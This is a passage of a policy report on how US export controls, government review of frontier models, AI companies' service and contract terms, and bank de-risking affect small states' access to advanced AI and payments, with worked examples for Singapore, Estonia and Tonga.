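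However, OpenAI was soon in a similar position. The government asked it to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to approved partners, and it did so on 26 June without an export order. Whatever part the feud played in Anthropic's case, officials were evidently willing to decide who could use another company's model too.

There are better reasons to expect the next suspension to be short than to expect none at all. Withdrawing a model also harms the United States. CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations, argues that European and Asian customers are now looking for less erratic suppliers. Rozenshtein thought the government wanted a quick settlement in June because a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. But that pressure comes from large markets, and it would be much weaker if an order affected only a few small ones.

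### Review before release

The government already had a plan for handling powerful new models when it suspended Anthropic's. On 2 June, ten days before Lutnick's letter, President Trump had signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models have advanced enough hacking abilities to count as "covered frontier models".

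A company can then let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners, whom the company and the government choose together. Taking part is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out using the process to create a compulsory licence for new models. The order also tells federal agencies to help American rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including these models where appropriate. There is no equivalent for hospitals or banks in allied countries.

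This arrangement can put a small state behind even if nobody suspends a model again. The order sets no limit on how long trusted partners may have a model to themselves. At the pace of progress that METR measured, a country that gets each model two months after the partners do would have models that handle tasks only about two-thirds as long.

It is doubtful that the review is fully voluntary in practice. Companies now know that the Commerce Department can send them an "is informed" letter if they refuse. After the June suspension, Anthropic promised to expand the government's early access to its most capable new models and to provide staff to help with testing. Tech Policy Press, an online magazine, describes the result as a de facto licensing regime, in which US authorities decide which models go to everyone and which go only to approved users.

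The details are still largely secret. In August an official said the administration had completed the framework for these reviews (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House had no plans to publish it, and American open-weight models were reportedly exempt (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*). The framework was still unpublished in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

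In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders still did not know, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing them with foreign governments. Until the second question is answered, a small state that wants early access for its cyber-defence agency cannot tell whether to negotiate with the company, with Washington or with both.

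In July, members of Congress and regulators were still considering export controls and licences for advanced models, according to the NCUSCR, an American organisation concerned with relations with China. On 15 November the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips and servers (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) likewise describes a rule about chips in foreign data centres. Neither account mentions people abroad who send prompts to a model, so the dispute from June appears to be unresolved.

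Rasser proposes replacing improvised orders with an independent US agency. If someone reported an urgent danger, the agency would have 72 hours to check the claim and could then impose a temporary, proportionate remedy, such as a software fix or narrower access. It would have to give written reasons within 30 days, and an order would lapse if the agency missed its deadlines. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the existing body that could do the technical work, has only about 30 staff.

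Rasser's plan would give small states published reasons for an order and a date by which it must end or be justified, neither of which they had in June. They would gain less from the plan's proposal that the United States and its allies recognise each other's security evaluations, because many small states have no body of experts who can test frontier models.

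## How do controls on chips and data centres reach small states?

A small state needs chips to run a model at home, even if it never trains one, and the best open-weight models require dozens. Owning chips would not have restored access to Fable 5 in June 2026, because Anthropic keeps the model's weights private, but a ministry with its own chips could have run another model without asking a foreign company. A state without chips has to rent them, often from an American cloud company that the US government can give orders to.

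Most of the best AI chips fall under American export law, even if a factory in Taiwan makes them and a Dutch trader sells them. The "foreign direct product rule" extends US jurisdiction to goods made abroad with American technology or software. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has kept the rule's worldwide scope for advanced computing, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A small state therefore can't avoid US licensing rules by buying from a seller in another country.

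The regulations rate chips by "total processing performance" (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a widely used chip from 2022, does about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its rating is 1,979 × 8, or roughly 15,800. A chip counts as advanced at 4,800, less than a third of the H100's rating, and some compact chips count as advanced at 1,600.

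### The three groups of the AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, the Biden administration published a rule that sorted countries into three groups. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence to send advanced chips to any country, with exceptions that depended on the destination.

Companies in 18 favoured allies could generally buy chips without a licence once they certified that they would meet certain conditions. Five of these allies are small states: Denmark, Finland, Ireland, New Zealand and Norway. The exception depended on where a company was headquartered as well as where it was located, so a data centre in Finland would not have qualified if its parent company was headquartered in Estonia.

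Strict controls stayed in place for Macau and countries under a US arms embargo. According to Johnson, the embargo list covers more than 20 countries, including China and Libya, a small state of about seven million people.

All other countries, including Singapore, Switzerland, Iceland and Tonga, fell into a middle group with caps on computing power. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were on the favoured list. Austria, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Malta and Slovenia were among those left out. A firm would have needed American permission to move a large batch of servers from Helsinki to Tallinn, although both cities are in the EU's single market.

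BIS gave two criteria for the favoured list. A government had to have measures against the diversion of advanced technology, and its firms had to work in an environment that encouraged them to use AI in the common interests of the United States and its allies. These criteria do not obviously explain why Ireland, which is outside NATO, was on the list while Estonia, a NATO member, was not.

The caps were generous to small states because every country in the middle group had the same default allocation for 2025 to 2027, 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s. That was one chip for every 28 people in Estonia and one for every 29,000 in India. A buyer could also get up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, under an exception for small quantities that the law firm Kelley Drye describes in *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*. Data-centre operators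 that wanted more could apply for a validated status with strict security conditions.

These limits would hardly have affected a hospital or tax office. They would have mattered much more to a small state that hoped to earn money by hosting data centres for foreign customers, because one large facility could have used up the whole national allocation.

The rule also required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models abroad. It did not cover open-weight models and put no new restrictions on using a model through an API. The government wanted to let people around the world use American models while keeping the weights and the largest clusters of chips in places it considered secure. The rule would have made it harder for Estonia or Singapore to have a leading American model hosted inside the country.

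None of this took effect in practice. Companies did not have to comply with most of the rule until 15 May 2025, and that month, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. But BIS did not formally rescind the rule until November 2026, and Morrison Foerster says it was unclear in the meantime which parts still applied. For eighteen months, a government planning a data centre could not tell from the regulations which rules would apply when its chips arrived.

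### The rule in force since November 2026

The replacement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), is an interim final rule, so it took effect before the public could comment on it. It has been in force since 19 November, and comments are open until 19 January 2027. The rule controls where chips go and, separately, which customers they serve.

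Sellers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. Singapore is the only small state among the five. The requirement also covers transfers within each country, so a Singaporean university would need a licence to buy used H100 servers from a local data centre. Companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States are exempt if the seller meets reporting requirements. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

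The control on customers applies to data centres everywhere. A seller needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will use the chips to provide more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to companies headquartered in embargoed countries or Macau. That limit equals about 760 Nvidia H100s, at 15,800 TPP each, or about 330 of the newer B200s, at about 36,000 TPP each.

This threshold limits service to those customers, not how many chips a small state can own or use itself. An Icelandic data centre with 5,000 H100s could use all of them for hospitals and universities in Iceland, or rent 700 to a Chinese company without a licence, but it would need a licence to rent that company 800. It would still need one if the 800 were split equally between two sites networked to work as one system, because the rule applies to the combined total across linked data centres.

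The control also covers a data centre that starts with European customers and later takes on a large Chinese one. Data centres already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence to continue. Systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products or posts are exempt.

The new rule is less restrictive than the Diffusion Rule for most small states but more restrictive for Singapore. It also restored older licence requirements for several groups of countries. These groups included Laos and Mongolia when BIS extended its chip controls to the groups in 2023.

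| Small states | Diffusion Rule, January 2025 (never enforced) | Rule in force since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark, Finland, Ireland, New Zealand, Norway | No licence for local companies that certified compliance | No licence based on destination |
| Estonia, Iceland, Luxembourg, Malta, Switzerland, Tonga | Small orders without a licence; larger ones within a national cap | No licence based on destination |
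| Singapore | Same as Estonia | Licence, except for US-headquartered companies |
| Laos, Mongolia | Same as Estonia | Licence |
| Libya | Strict controls on countries under a US arms embargo | Strict controls on countries under a US arms embargo |

BIS also deleted the Diffusion Rule's export category for closed model weights. That removes a standing obstacle to hosting an American model abroad, but it doesn't stop the Commerce Department from sending a provider another letter like the one Anthropic received in June.

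### Diversion to China and the cost to Singapore

The official reason for singling out the five countries is diversion, in which controlled goods reach someone the exporting government wanted to exclude. A buyer can declare that servers are for a data centre in Singapore and then ship them to China. The servers can also stay in Singapore while a Chinese company rents them over the internet. The law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that export controls had not stopped such rentals, because BIS's 2009 advice on cloud services also covered computing power.

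Much of the concern centres on Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and built data centres across South-east Asia. Garekar (2026) reports in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* that authorities in Singapore and the United States are investigating the company. Johnson cites reports that some of the chips may have gone to China. Garekar writes that until the new rule it was not illegal for these data centres to serve Chinese companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance. BIS may disagree with part of this account, since Morrison Foerster find contestable claims in the rule about whether earlier arrangements were legal.

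The case for limiting rentals is fairly strong, because a ban on selling chips to China achieves much less if Chinese companies can rent the same chips in Malaysia. The chairman of the US House committee on China welcomed the rule as closing a loophole (Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026)).

The case for requiring a licence for nearly every non-American buyer in Singapore is weaker. The control on customers already covers large rentals, so the extra licence mainly guards against smuggling, and it applies to local hospitals as well as suspicious trading companies. Washington also accepts some sales to China. In January 2026 BIS eased its review of applications to sell China chips rated below 21,000 TPP, which include Nvidia's H200 (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). The two policies are compatible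 if the aim is to let Washington decide who gets chips and how many. But even Singaporean companies with no Chinese customers must now wait for Washington's decision.

Garekar expects a two-tier market in Singapore, in which local and other non-American operators will need licences but Amazon, Microsoft and Google will not. If a Singaporean company and Amazon compete to run a bank's AI system, Amazon can order more chips immediately, while the Singaporean company has to apply for a licence first. Data centres will also have to find out who owns their customers, directly and indirectly, which is a serious burden in a city where companies from all over the world set up subsidiaries.

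A trading hub also has a lot to lose if Washington thinks it is enforcing the rules badly. BIS warns that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, further licence requirements or a lower status in the US export system. Yet Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs has complained that the US Department of Justice and the FBI did little to help its investigations, despite repeated requests.

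Singapore has at least been able to negotiate, unlike the small states that learned of the June suspension from the news. Its government said it was talking to US officials about the scope of the rule and "trusted access" for Singaporean companies. On 1 December Jacob Helberg, the US Under Secretary of State for Economic Affairs, praised the country's cooperation and said it could help shape a standard for trusted data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore can shape standard for trusted AI data centres* (2026). His praise did not remove the licence requirement, but Singapore can offer things Washington wants, such as investigations of smugglers and information about who owns local companies.

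A country's status can also improve. In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) gave more favourable export treatment to the United Arab Emirates, another data-centre hub, with about 11 million people. Size and diversion risk are evidently not the only factors, and a hub with enough to offer may be able to negotiate better terms.

### Buying a modest public cluster

Suppose a government wants 64 H100s to run an open-weight model for its own offices. Their combined total processing performance (TPP) is about one million, a twelfth of the threshold for serving companies from embargoed countries, so the government would stay under the limit even if it rented every chip to a Chinese company.

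Estonia no longer needs a licence to buy this cluster because of where it is located. The seller must still check who will own and use the chips, and those checks cost more per chip on an order of 64 than on an order of 10,000, so some sellers may prefer larger customers.

A government agency in Singapore needs a licence for the same order. Under the Diffusion Rule, it could have bought up to 1,700 H100s a year after the seller notified BIS, but that exception seems to have disappeared with most of the others. The agency ought to be a strong applicant because it has no obvious reason to send its chips to China. It could avoid the wait for a licence by renting from an American company's data centre in Singapore, but that company would control the machines.

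A small state's choice of contractor can affect its access to chips more than the size of its cluster does. Since 2023, sellers have needed a US licence to supply advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever those companies operate. Quartz (2026) reported that BIS repeated this in guidance in May 2026. If a small state lets a Chinese company build and own its national data centre, the seller will need a licence to supply even a few advanced American chips.

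A state that can buy chips without a licence today could later join Singapore on the list, and would then need licences to replace its chips or add to them. This risk is a reason to buy a modest cluster, with some spares, before a licence is needed. But chips become outdated quickly. A B200 has more than twice the rating of an H100, so a government that buys far ahead of its needs may be left with expensive machines that struggle to run newer models.

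## When do AI companies withhold, delay or change their service?

A small state that uses AI through a chatbot or an API depends on a company being willing to serve it. The company can refuse even if no government orders it to. It can also keep serving the state but raise prices, change its rules or give new models to other customers first.

A simple model of the decision compares what a company earns in a country with what it spends and risks there. The company stays if:

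users × yearly margin per user > fixed cost + chance of a penalty × size of the penalty

Suppose an AI company has 20,000 users in a country and earns $60 a year from each after paying to run the model, or $1.2 million in total. Legal advice, tax registration and customer checks cost $500,000 a year. The company also faces a 1 percent chance each year of a $100 million penalty for serving someone under sanctions, which averages $1 million a year. Together these costs come to $1.5 million, more than the company earns there, so it leaves. In a country with 200,000 users, it would earn $12 million and stay unless the annual chance of a penalty was above 11.5 percent.

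With these invented figures, the company needs 25,000 users to break even, which is about a quarter of Tonga's population. A government can reduce the risk of a penalty more easily than it can increase its population. If a reliable public register of company owners halved that risk, the company's costs would fall to $1 million and it would stay in the smaller country too. Banks that left small countries in the 2010s faced a similar calculation.

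The model leaves out a cost that arises when computing power is scarce. If the machines serving those 20,000 people could earn $70 per user elsewhere, continuing to serve the small country costs the company $200,000 a year in lost profit. Kenneth Tiong, an opposition member of Singapore's parliament, raised this problem in May 2026. The Online Citizen's *Kenneth Tiong warns ESR omits critical frontier AI access risk facing Singapore* (2026) reports that he drew on the analyst Anton Leicht, who expects security concerns, scarce computing power and American strategy to limit access to frontier models. Tiong, who is also a director of an AI applications company, criticised a government economic review for treating food and energy, but not AI, as supplies that need protecting.

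He also suspects that current prices are too low to last. He pays about $200 a month for an AI coding subscription, which he thinks is heavily subsidised. If he is right, the provider may already lose money on its heaviest users, and it would probably raise prices or limit use long before it considered leaving a country.

### Which small states the companies serve

AI companies' published lists of supported countries allow a rough test of the model. By UN population estimates for 2023, 99 UN members have fewer than 10 million people. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Supported Countries* and Google's list for its Gemini API each include 98 of them, and Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude?* includes 94.

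| Company and date of list | Service | Small UN members covered | Small UN members missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June 2026 | ChatGPT | 98 of 99 | Belarus |
| Google, June 2026 | Gemini API | 98 of 99 | Belarus |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Claude | 94 of 99 | Belarus, Central African Republic, Eritrea, Libya, Nicaragua |

These lists don't support the idea that companies leave out countries because they are small. Tuvalu, with fewer than 10,000 people, is on all three, while Ethiopia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, with more than 100 million people each, are missing from Anthropic's. The fixed cost of offering a standard service in Tuvalu must be far below the $500,000 in the example, because a company that opens no office there, offers no local-language support and takes payment by international card has very few expenses.

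Sanctions and related legal risks explain the absences better. Belarus is under broad American and European sanctions, and the United States has had arms embargoes on all five countries missing from Anthropic's list. An arms embargo doesn't forbid selling a chatbot subscription, and OpenAI and Google serve four of the five. Anthropic's list doesn't include reasons, but the company was probably more cautious than OpenAI and Google about the risk of serving the wrong customer. Anthropic does serve Lebanon, which has also been under a US arms embargo, so it didn't simply copy the embargo list.

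AI companies show some signs of neglecting places that are not UN members. Kosovo, the Cook Islands and Niue appear on Google's list but not on the other two. French Polynesia is missing from Google's list, although France, Réunion and New Caledonia are on it. This looks like an oversight, and a territory of about 280,000 people may need a long time to get Google to correct it.

A small state can even get access sooner than a larger market with more demanding laws. VentureBeat's *Anthropic brings Claude AI to more countries but still no Canada* describes an early expansion to 95 countries, including many small states. Canada had to wait, although it was much richer and larger than most of them. The Claude chatbot did not open in the European Union until May 2024, so Estonia and Malta waited along with Germany. Small EU members gain bargaining power from belonging to a large market, but they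 also face any delay its rules cause.

A country's place on a list of supported countries only permits people there to use the service. It doesn't guarantee that the service works well in the local language or that the permission will last. Losing that place can also affect people outside the country. OpenAI warns that it may block or suspend anyone who uses its services, or offers them to others, in an unsupported country. Customers who pay with a method from such a country also lose access, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*. For example, an Estonian consultant who works in Belarus for a week may still get error messages after returning to Tallinn.

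### Customers with the wrong owners

A company in a supported country can still be ineligible because of who owns it. Anthropic already refused to serve customers inside China, but some had kept using Claude through subsidiaries abroad. In September 2025 it stopped serving companies more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by firms from unsupported countries such as China and Russia. A lawyer quoted in RTÉ's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* called this the first formal, public ban of its kind by a major American AI company.

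Anthropic argued that the laws of authoritarian states could force the companies it banned to share data or work with intelligence agencies. It was also worried about distillation, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*. China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said he was not familiar with the case but that China opposed using technology and trade as political weapons.

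An Anthropic executive put the lost revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, so fear of fines alone may not explain the decision. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly supported technology sanctions on China. The security argument also had a commercial side, because the company was worth $183 billion at the time and a 0.2 percent loss of that value from distillation by rivals would have cost investors about $366 million.

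OpenAI and Google have confirmed that they supply AI services to Singapore-registered subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, according to *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms* (Constantin, 2026). The sales are legal, although the Pentagon has put all three parent companies on a list of firms it accuses of links to the Chinese military.

A Singaporean logistics firm with a 55 percent Chinese owner can therefore use ChatGPT or Gemini but not Claude. If the Chinese owner held only 45 percent, the firm could use all three. Singapore's government wants foreign investment, but an investor who buys a majority of a local firm may cause that firm to lose one of its AI suppliers. The same rule would apply to a Lithuanian company with a Belarusian majority owner or a Maltese company with a Libyan majority owner, because Anthropic doesn't support Belarus or Libya either.

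### Two customers who lost Microsoft services

Two disputes from 2025 show how sanctions can affect customers who have not broken their contracts. Both concerned Microsoft's ordinary business services rather than AI models, but an AI company under the same legal pressure would face similar choices.

In February 2025 President Trump authorised sanctions against the International Criminal Court in The Hague, and the United States sanctioned its prosecutor, Karim Khan. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Microsoft said it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court, but acknowledged that the sanctioned official had been disconnected. It said it had been in contact with the court throughout.

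The two accounts agree that Khan lost his Microsoft email, but differ on whether Microsoft cut off the court or only him, and on how far the court took part in the decision. Either way, the company had little commercial reason to take a risk for him. If a mailbox earns $100 a year, even a one-in-10,000 chance of a $10 million penalty has an expected cost of $1,000, ten times as much. A minister or central banker under US sanctions could expect the same treatment from an AI company, even if their country otherwise had friendly relations with Washington. The court later chose to replace its Microsoft office software with openDesk, a German open-source package.

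Nayara Energy, a private company, runs a large oil refinery in India, and the Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49 percent of the company. The European Union put Nayara under sanctions on 18 July 2025, and Microsoft suspended its services to Nayara four days later. Nayara lost access to its own data and to tools it had paid for. It sued in the Delhi High Court, arguing that Microsoft had acted without notice and on its own reading of European law, and that neither American nor Indian law required the suspension. Microsoft restored the services by 30 July. It said it was committed to its customers in India and was discussing continuity of service with the EU.

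Rosneft's stake in Nayara would have narrowly passed Anthropic's 50 percent test, but that did not help Nayara because the EU had sanctioned the company itself. The size of the Indian market didn't prevent Microsoft's suspension either. The penalty Microsoft risked depended on its European business, which was worth far more than one Indian refinery's subscriptions. A small state therefore has to watch the sanctions policy of every large market where its supplier does business, not only that of the supplier's home government.

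Nayara got its services back after about eight days, having sued in a court that Microsoft had good reason to take seriously. A company could also sue in Fiji, but a supplier with no office or assets there might take the lawsuit less seriously.

### Who gets new models first

AI companies may withhold a new model even from customers in good standing. When Project Glasswing began in April 2026, Anthropic gave only about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. It feared that without safeguards, attackers could use the model to exploit the many existing software flaws, and that adversaries of the United States and its allies would benefit.

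AI companies have a good reason to start with a small group. Every new customer is another place from which someone could steal or misuse access, so it makes sense to choose the organisations that can protect the most people. A company that fixes a flaw in a popular web browser protects users in every country, while Tonga's customs service would protect only Tonga by fixing its own system. This reasoning puts nearly all small states near the back of the queue, even if nobody has anything against them.

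They still benefit, like all customers, when the makers of common software fix flaws that partners find. Partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*. But these repairs don't fix a system that a ministry commissioned for itself, and they can help attackers find the flaws in machines that nobody updates.

Anthropic wanted to expand the programme from about 50 to 120 organisations in the spring, but the White House also blocked that plan, citing national security and the supply of computing power, according to ORF Middle East, a research institute. Germany's central bank publicly called for European access. Switzerland's financial regulator warned that making such models broadly available without controls would itself be a systemic risk, but neither institution could compel Anthropic to act.

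In June, after weeks of work with the US government and others, Anthropic announced about 150 more partners but declined to name them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Tech Newsday's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos to 150 organizations across 15 countries* repeats a Financial Times list of 14 countries. Only two of them, Switzerland and New Zealand, have fewer than 10 million people, and Singapore is not included. The reported members also included NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Estonia belongs to both organisations, so it may have benefited indirectly if they shared what they found.

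OpenAI's GPT-5.6 followed a similar path, but more quickly. On 26 June, OpenAI released the strongest version, Sol, to about 20 partners approved by the US government, according to *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview* (Constantin, 2026). Chief executive Sam Altman told staff that the government would approve access "customer by customer", according to *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026). OpenAI complied but opposed making government previews a permanent requirement, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Rollout To Trusted Partners*.

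*OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* (Stan, 2026) reported on 8 July that the Commerce Department had soon cleared the model for wide release. The 12-day delay is small, reducing the length of tasks a country's models can handle by about 7 percent at the pace of progress METR measures. The wait after Mythos Preview was longer. Fable 5 came about two months later, and because of its extra safeguards the public never got quite what the partners had.

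### Singapore's answer

On 5 May 2026 Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state in Singapore, told parliament that the government had no access to Mythos and knew of no local bank that had it. He added that Singapore did not take early access to each new frontier model for granted, according to the text of his answer published by the country's digital ministry, MDDI (2026).

He also played down the loss. He said that GPT-5.5 was more widely available and had comparable hacking abilities, and that open-source models would probably catch up within months. Meanwhile, the government would rely on published evaluations, threat intelligence and its contacts with AI companies. This approach is sensible, but as Tan acknowledged, Singapore couldn't test the model without access to it, so it had to trust what others found.

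After the June suspension, Tiong asked what lag behind the frontier would be acceptable. The ministry did not give a number in its written reply (MDDI, 2026). It argued that frontier models help with specific tasks, such as advanced research and cybersecurity, but that these make up a small part of demand. It expected export controls and geopolitics to keep shaping access, and planned to use several providers. This is probably right for most offices, but it is less reassuring for the cyber-defence agency, because cybersecurity is one of the tasks the ministry said frontier models help with.

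Singapore has also sought access through a reseller. On 12 June, the same date as the order against Anthropic, it signed an agreement with Microsoft to explore access to frontier models for safety testing. Microsoft's cloud offers models from both OpenAI and Anthropic (Lee, 2026, *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI*). But a reseller can sell only the models that the developer and the US government allow it to sell.

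Singapore accepts restricted access in principle. In October its coordinating minister for national security, K Shanmugam, compared the most advanced AI security tools to powerful weapons and said there were good reasons to control who gets them. According to AsiaOne's *Govt seeking co-operation with frontier AI firms on transparency and early warning* (2026), his main request to the companies was to tell governments at once when something goes wrong. That may be easier to get than early access, because a warning puts little burden on a company and does not give anyone else access to a dangerous model.

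### Models that may never go on sale

A company may also decide never to put a model on general sale. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for the general public, Bloomberg Government reports, but shared it with its Glasswing partners. A company with the same worry about a later model could keep it for its own staff.

If AI companies kept their best models private, a small state could have the newest model on the market and still be far behind. It couldn't measure the gap, because outsiders can only compare models they can test. Large countries would be excluded too, except those where the companies do their own work. A company could also use its private model to write software or design drugs and then sell the results, competing with foreign firms that couldn't buy the model.

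A decision to withhold a model might still be right. Small states are as vulnerable to an uncontrollable model as anyone else, and more vulnerable to cyberattacks than countries with large defence budgets. They need to get safe models on the same terms as others, and to know why a company has withheld a model.

### What the contracts promise

Ordinary contracts give customers little protection from these decisions. Anthropic's commercial terms of June 2025, a fairly typical example, applied to businesses using its API. They allowed the company to suspend service if the law prohibited it, if it saw a security risk, or if serving the customer became materially more expensive. Anthropic promised reasonable efforts to give notice but set no fixed period, and it accepted no liability for losses from a suspension. These terms covered a government order like the one in June 2026, but the cost clause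 also allowed Anthropic to suspend customers in a country because serving them had become too expensive.

Anthropic could also end the contract without giving a reason, or raise its prices, with 30 days' notice in either case. Suppose a ministry has budgeted $200,000 for a year of API use, and the price rises by 50 percent halfway through. The ministry has a month to find another $50,000, use the model less, or move to another provider, and government budgets seldom change that fast.

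Companies also retire old models, because it is expensive to keep machines ready for models that few people use. In 2025, Anthropic's policy was to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. Chatbot users may get less notice. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same day but kept it available through the API. After complaints, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back to ChatGPT for paying users.

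A replacement model may be better on average and still cause problems for some users. Suppose a health service in Laos has spent three months checking that a model translates medical advice correctly into Lao. It would have to repeat those checks with the new model, and 60 days would not be enough. A large customer could assign more people to the checks, but a small state may have only one or two who can do them.

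Identity checks can also cause delays for small offices. In April 2025 OpenAI began requiring some organisations to verify their identity before using its most advanced models through the API. Someone had to present a government-issued identity document from a supported country, and each document could verify only one organisation every 90 days. If one official used the same document to verify three government agencies, the third would have to wait about six months.

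A court can prevent an AI company from keeping its promises about data. OpenAI normally deleted API data after 30 days, but in May 2025 a US court hearing a copyright case ordered it to preserve data that it would otherwise have deleted. The obligation lasted until September. Customers were exempt if they had a special agreement that OpenAI would store none of their data. A small state should ask for such an agreement before it sends confidential documents to an American model, since it will have no say in a lawsuit between American companies.

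A customer that loses service can usually recover little from the provider. Anthropic's 2025 terms generally capped its liability at the fees the customer had paid over the previous 12 months. Under that cap, a tax office that pays $240,000 a year and spends $1 million rebuilding its systems could recover at most $240,000. It would recover nothing if the cause was a suspension that the contract allowed. Large customers can negotiate better terms, and a government that buys for the whole country may be able to as well.

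## What happened when international banks withdrew from small countries?

Large international banks had to decide whether small countries were worth serving long before AI companies did. Since about 2011, many of them have closed accounts through which banks in small countries made and received international payments. This is a well-documented case of de-risking, in which a supplier drops a whole class of customers or countries because serving them costs or risks more than it earns.

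### How money gets from Auckland to Tonga

Suppose a woman in Auckland sends NZ$200 to her mother in Tonga, and the mother's bank has an account at the daughter's bank. The daughter's bank takes NZ$200 and a fee from the daughter's account, adds the NZ$200 to the Tongan bank's account, and sends the Tongan bank a SWIFT message naming the mother. The Tongan bank then pays the mother in Tongan pa'anga out of its own funds. The New Zealand bank is called the "correspondent" and the Tongan bank the "respondent".

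The Tongan bank can use the same NZ$200 to pay a New Zealand supplier on behalf of a shop in Tonga. If the New Zealand bank closes the account, the mother can't get her money this way and the shop can't pay its supplier, even though nobody involved is short of funds.

Payments in US dollars work in much the same way, but the chain of banks normally has to include one that can settle dollars in the United States. A Tongan bank that loses its American correspondent can ask an Australian bank to pass on its payments. This adds another fee and another set of checks, and the Australian bank has to accept the risk. If no foreign bank will do this for any bank in Tonga, businesses there can't pay or receive US dollars through the banking system.

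Tonga is vulnerable to bank withdrawals because remittances equal 43 percent of its economic output, according to the World Bank's *Pacific Strengthening Correspondent Banking Relationships Project* (2024). In early 2024, migrants in Australia and New Zealand paid on average between 8.7 and 11.2 percent to send money to Samoa, Vanuatu and Tonga. On a transfer of US$200, that is about US$17 to US$22, compared with US$6 under the United Nations target of 3 percent.

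The Tonga Development Bank found a cheaper way to transfer money from New Zealand to Tonga. A customer in New Zealand buys a voucher in New Zealand dollars, and the bank makes the same value available in Tonga. This costs less than 4 percent on a US$200 transfer. The bank doesn't have to move money across the border for each voucher, but it presumably still needs an account in New Zealand to hold what its customers pay.

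### How many relationships ended

The main evidence comes from SWIFT's records of payment messages. Rice and von Peter (2020) analysed these records in *On the global retreat of correspondent banks* for the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks. The worldwide number of "active correspondents", banks that had exchanged payment messages with banks in another country, fell by 20 percent between 2011 and 2018, while the value of payments rose. The number of country pairs with any payment traffic fell from 10,800 to 9,800.

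BIS figures for the same period show that every region lost correspondents:

| Region | Fall in active correspondents, 2011–2018 (%) |
|---|---|
| Americas outside Northern America, including the Caribbean | 30.5 |
| Africa | 22.9 |
| Europe outside Eastern Europe | 22.6 |
| Eastern Europe | 21.1 |
| Oceania, including Australia and New Zealand | 20.9 |
| Asia | 19.4 |
| Northern America | 12.2 |

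Small islands lost a larger share of their correspondents than these regional averages show. By 2019 small island developing states and dependent territories had lost 41 percent of their active correspondents, compared with 23 percent in advanced economies (BIS's *New correspondent banking data*). The World Bank's *Safeguarding Financial Lifelines in the Pacific* (2025) puts the fall in the Pacific since 2011 at 60 percent, twice the world average. This is much larger than the fall for Oceania in the table, partly because it covers more years and probably also because Australia and New Zealand lower the Oceania figure.

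Losses varied widely between Caribbean countries, according to an IMF paper that uses surveys of banks. There is no equally clear single figure for the region.

Losing the same percentage of correspondent banks is also more dangerous for a country that starts with few. After a 40 percent loss, a country that had 50 still has 30, but one that had five has only three, and may have just one that handles US dollars.

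The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which monitors the world's financial system, found that the number of active correspondent banks fell by 23 percent for dollar payments and 20.8 percent for euro payments between 2011 and 2017. ABA Banking Journal (2018) reports that the board also worried about concentration. As fewer banks handle more of the payments, the failure of one can do more damage.

### Why the banks left

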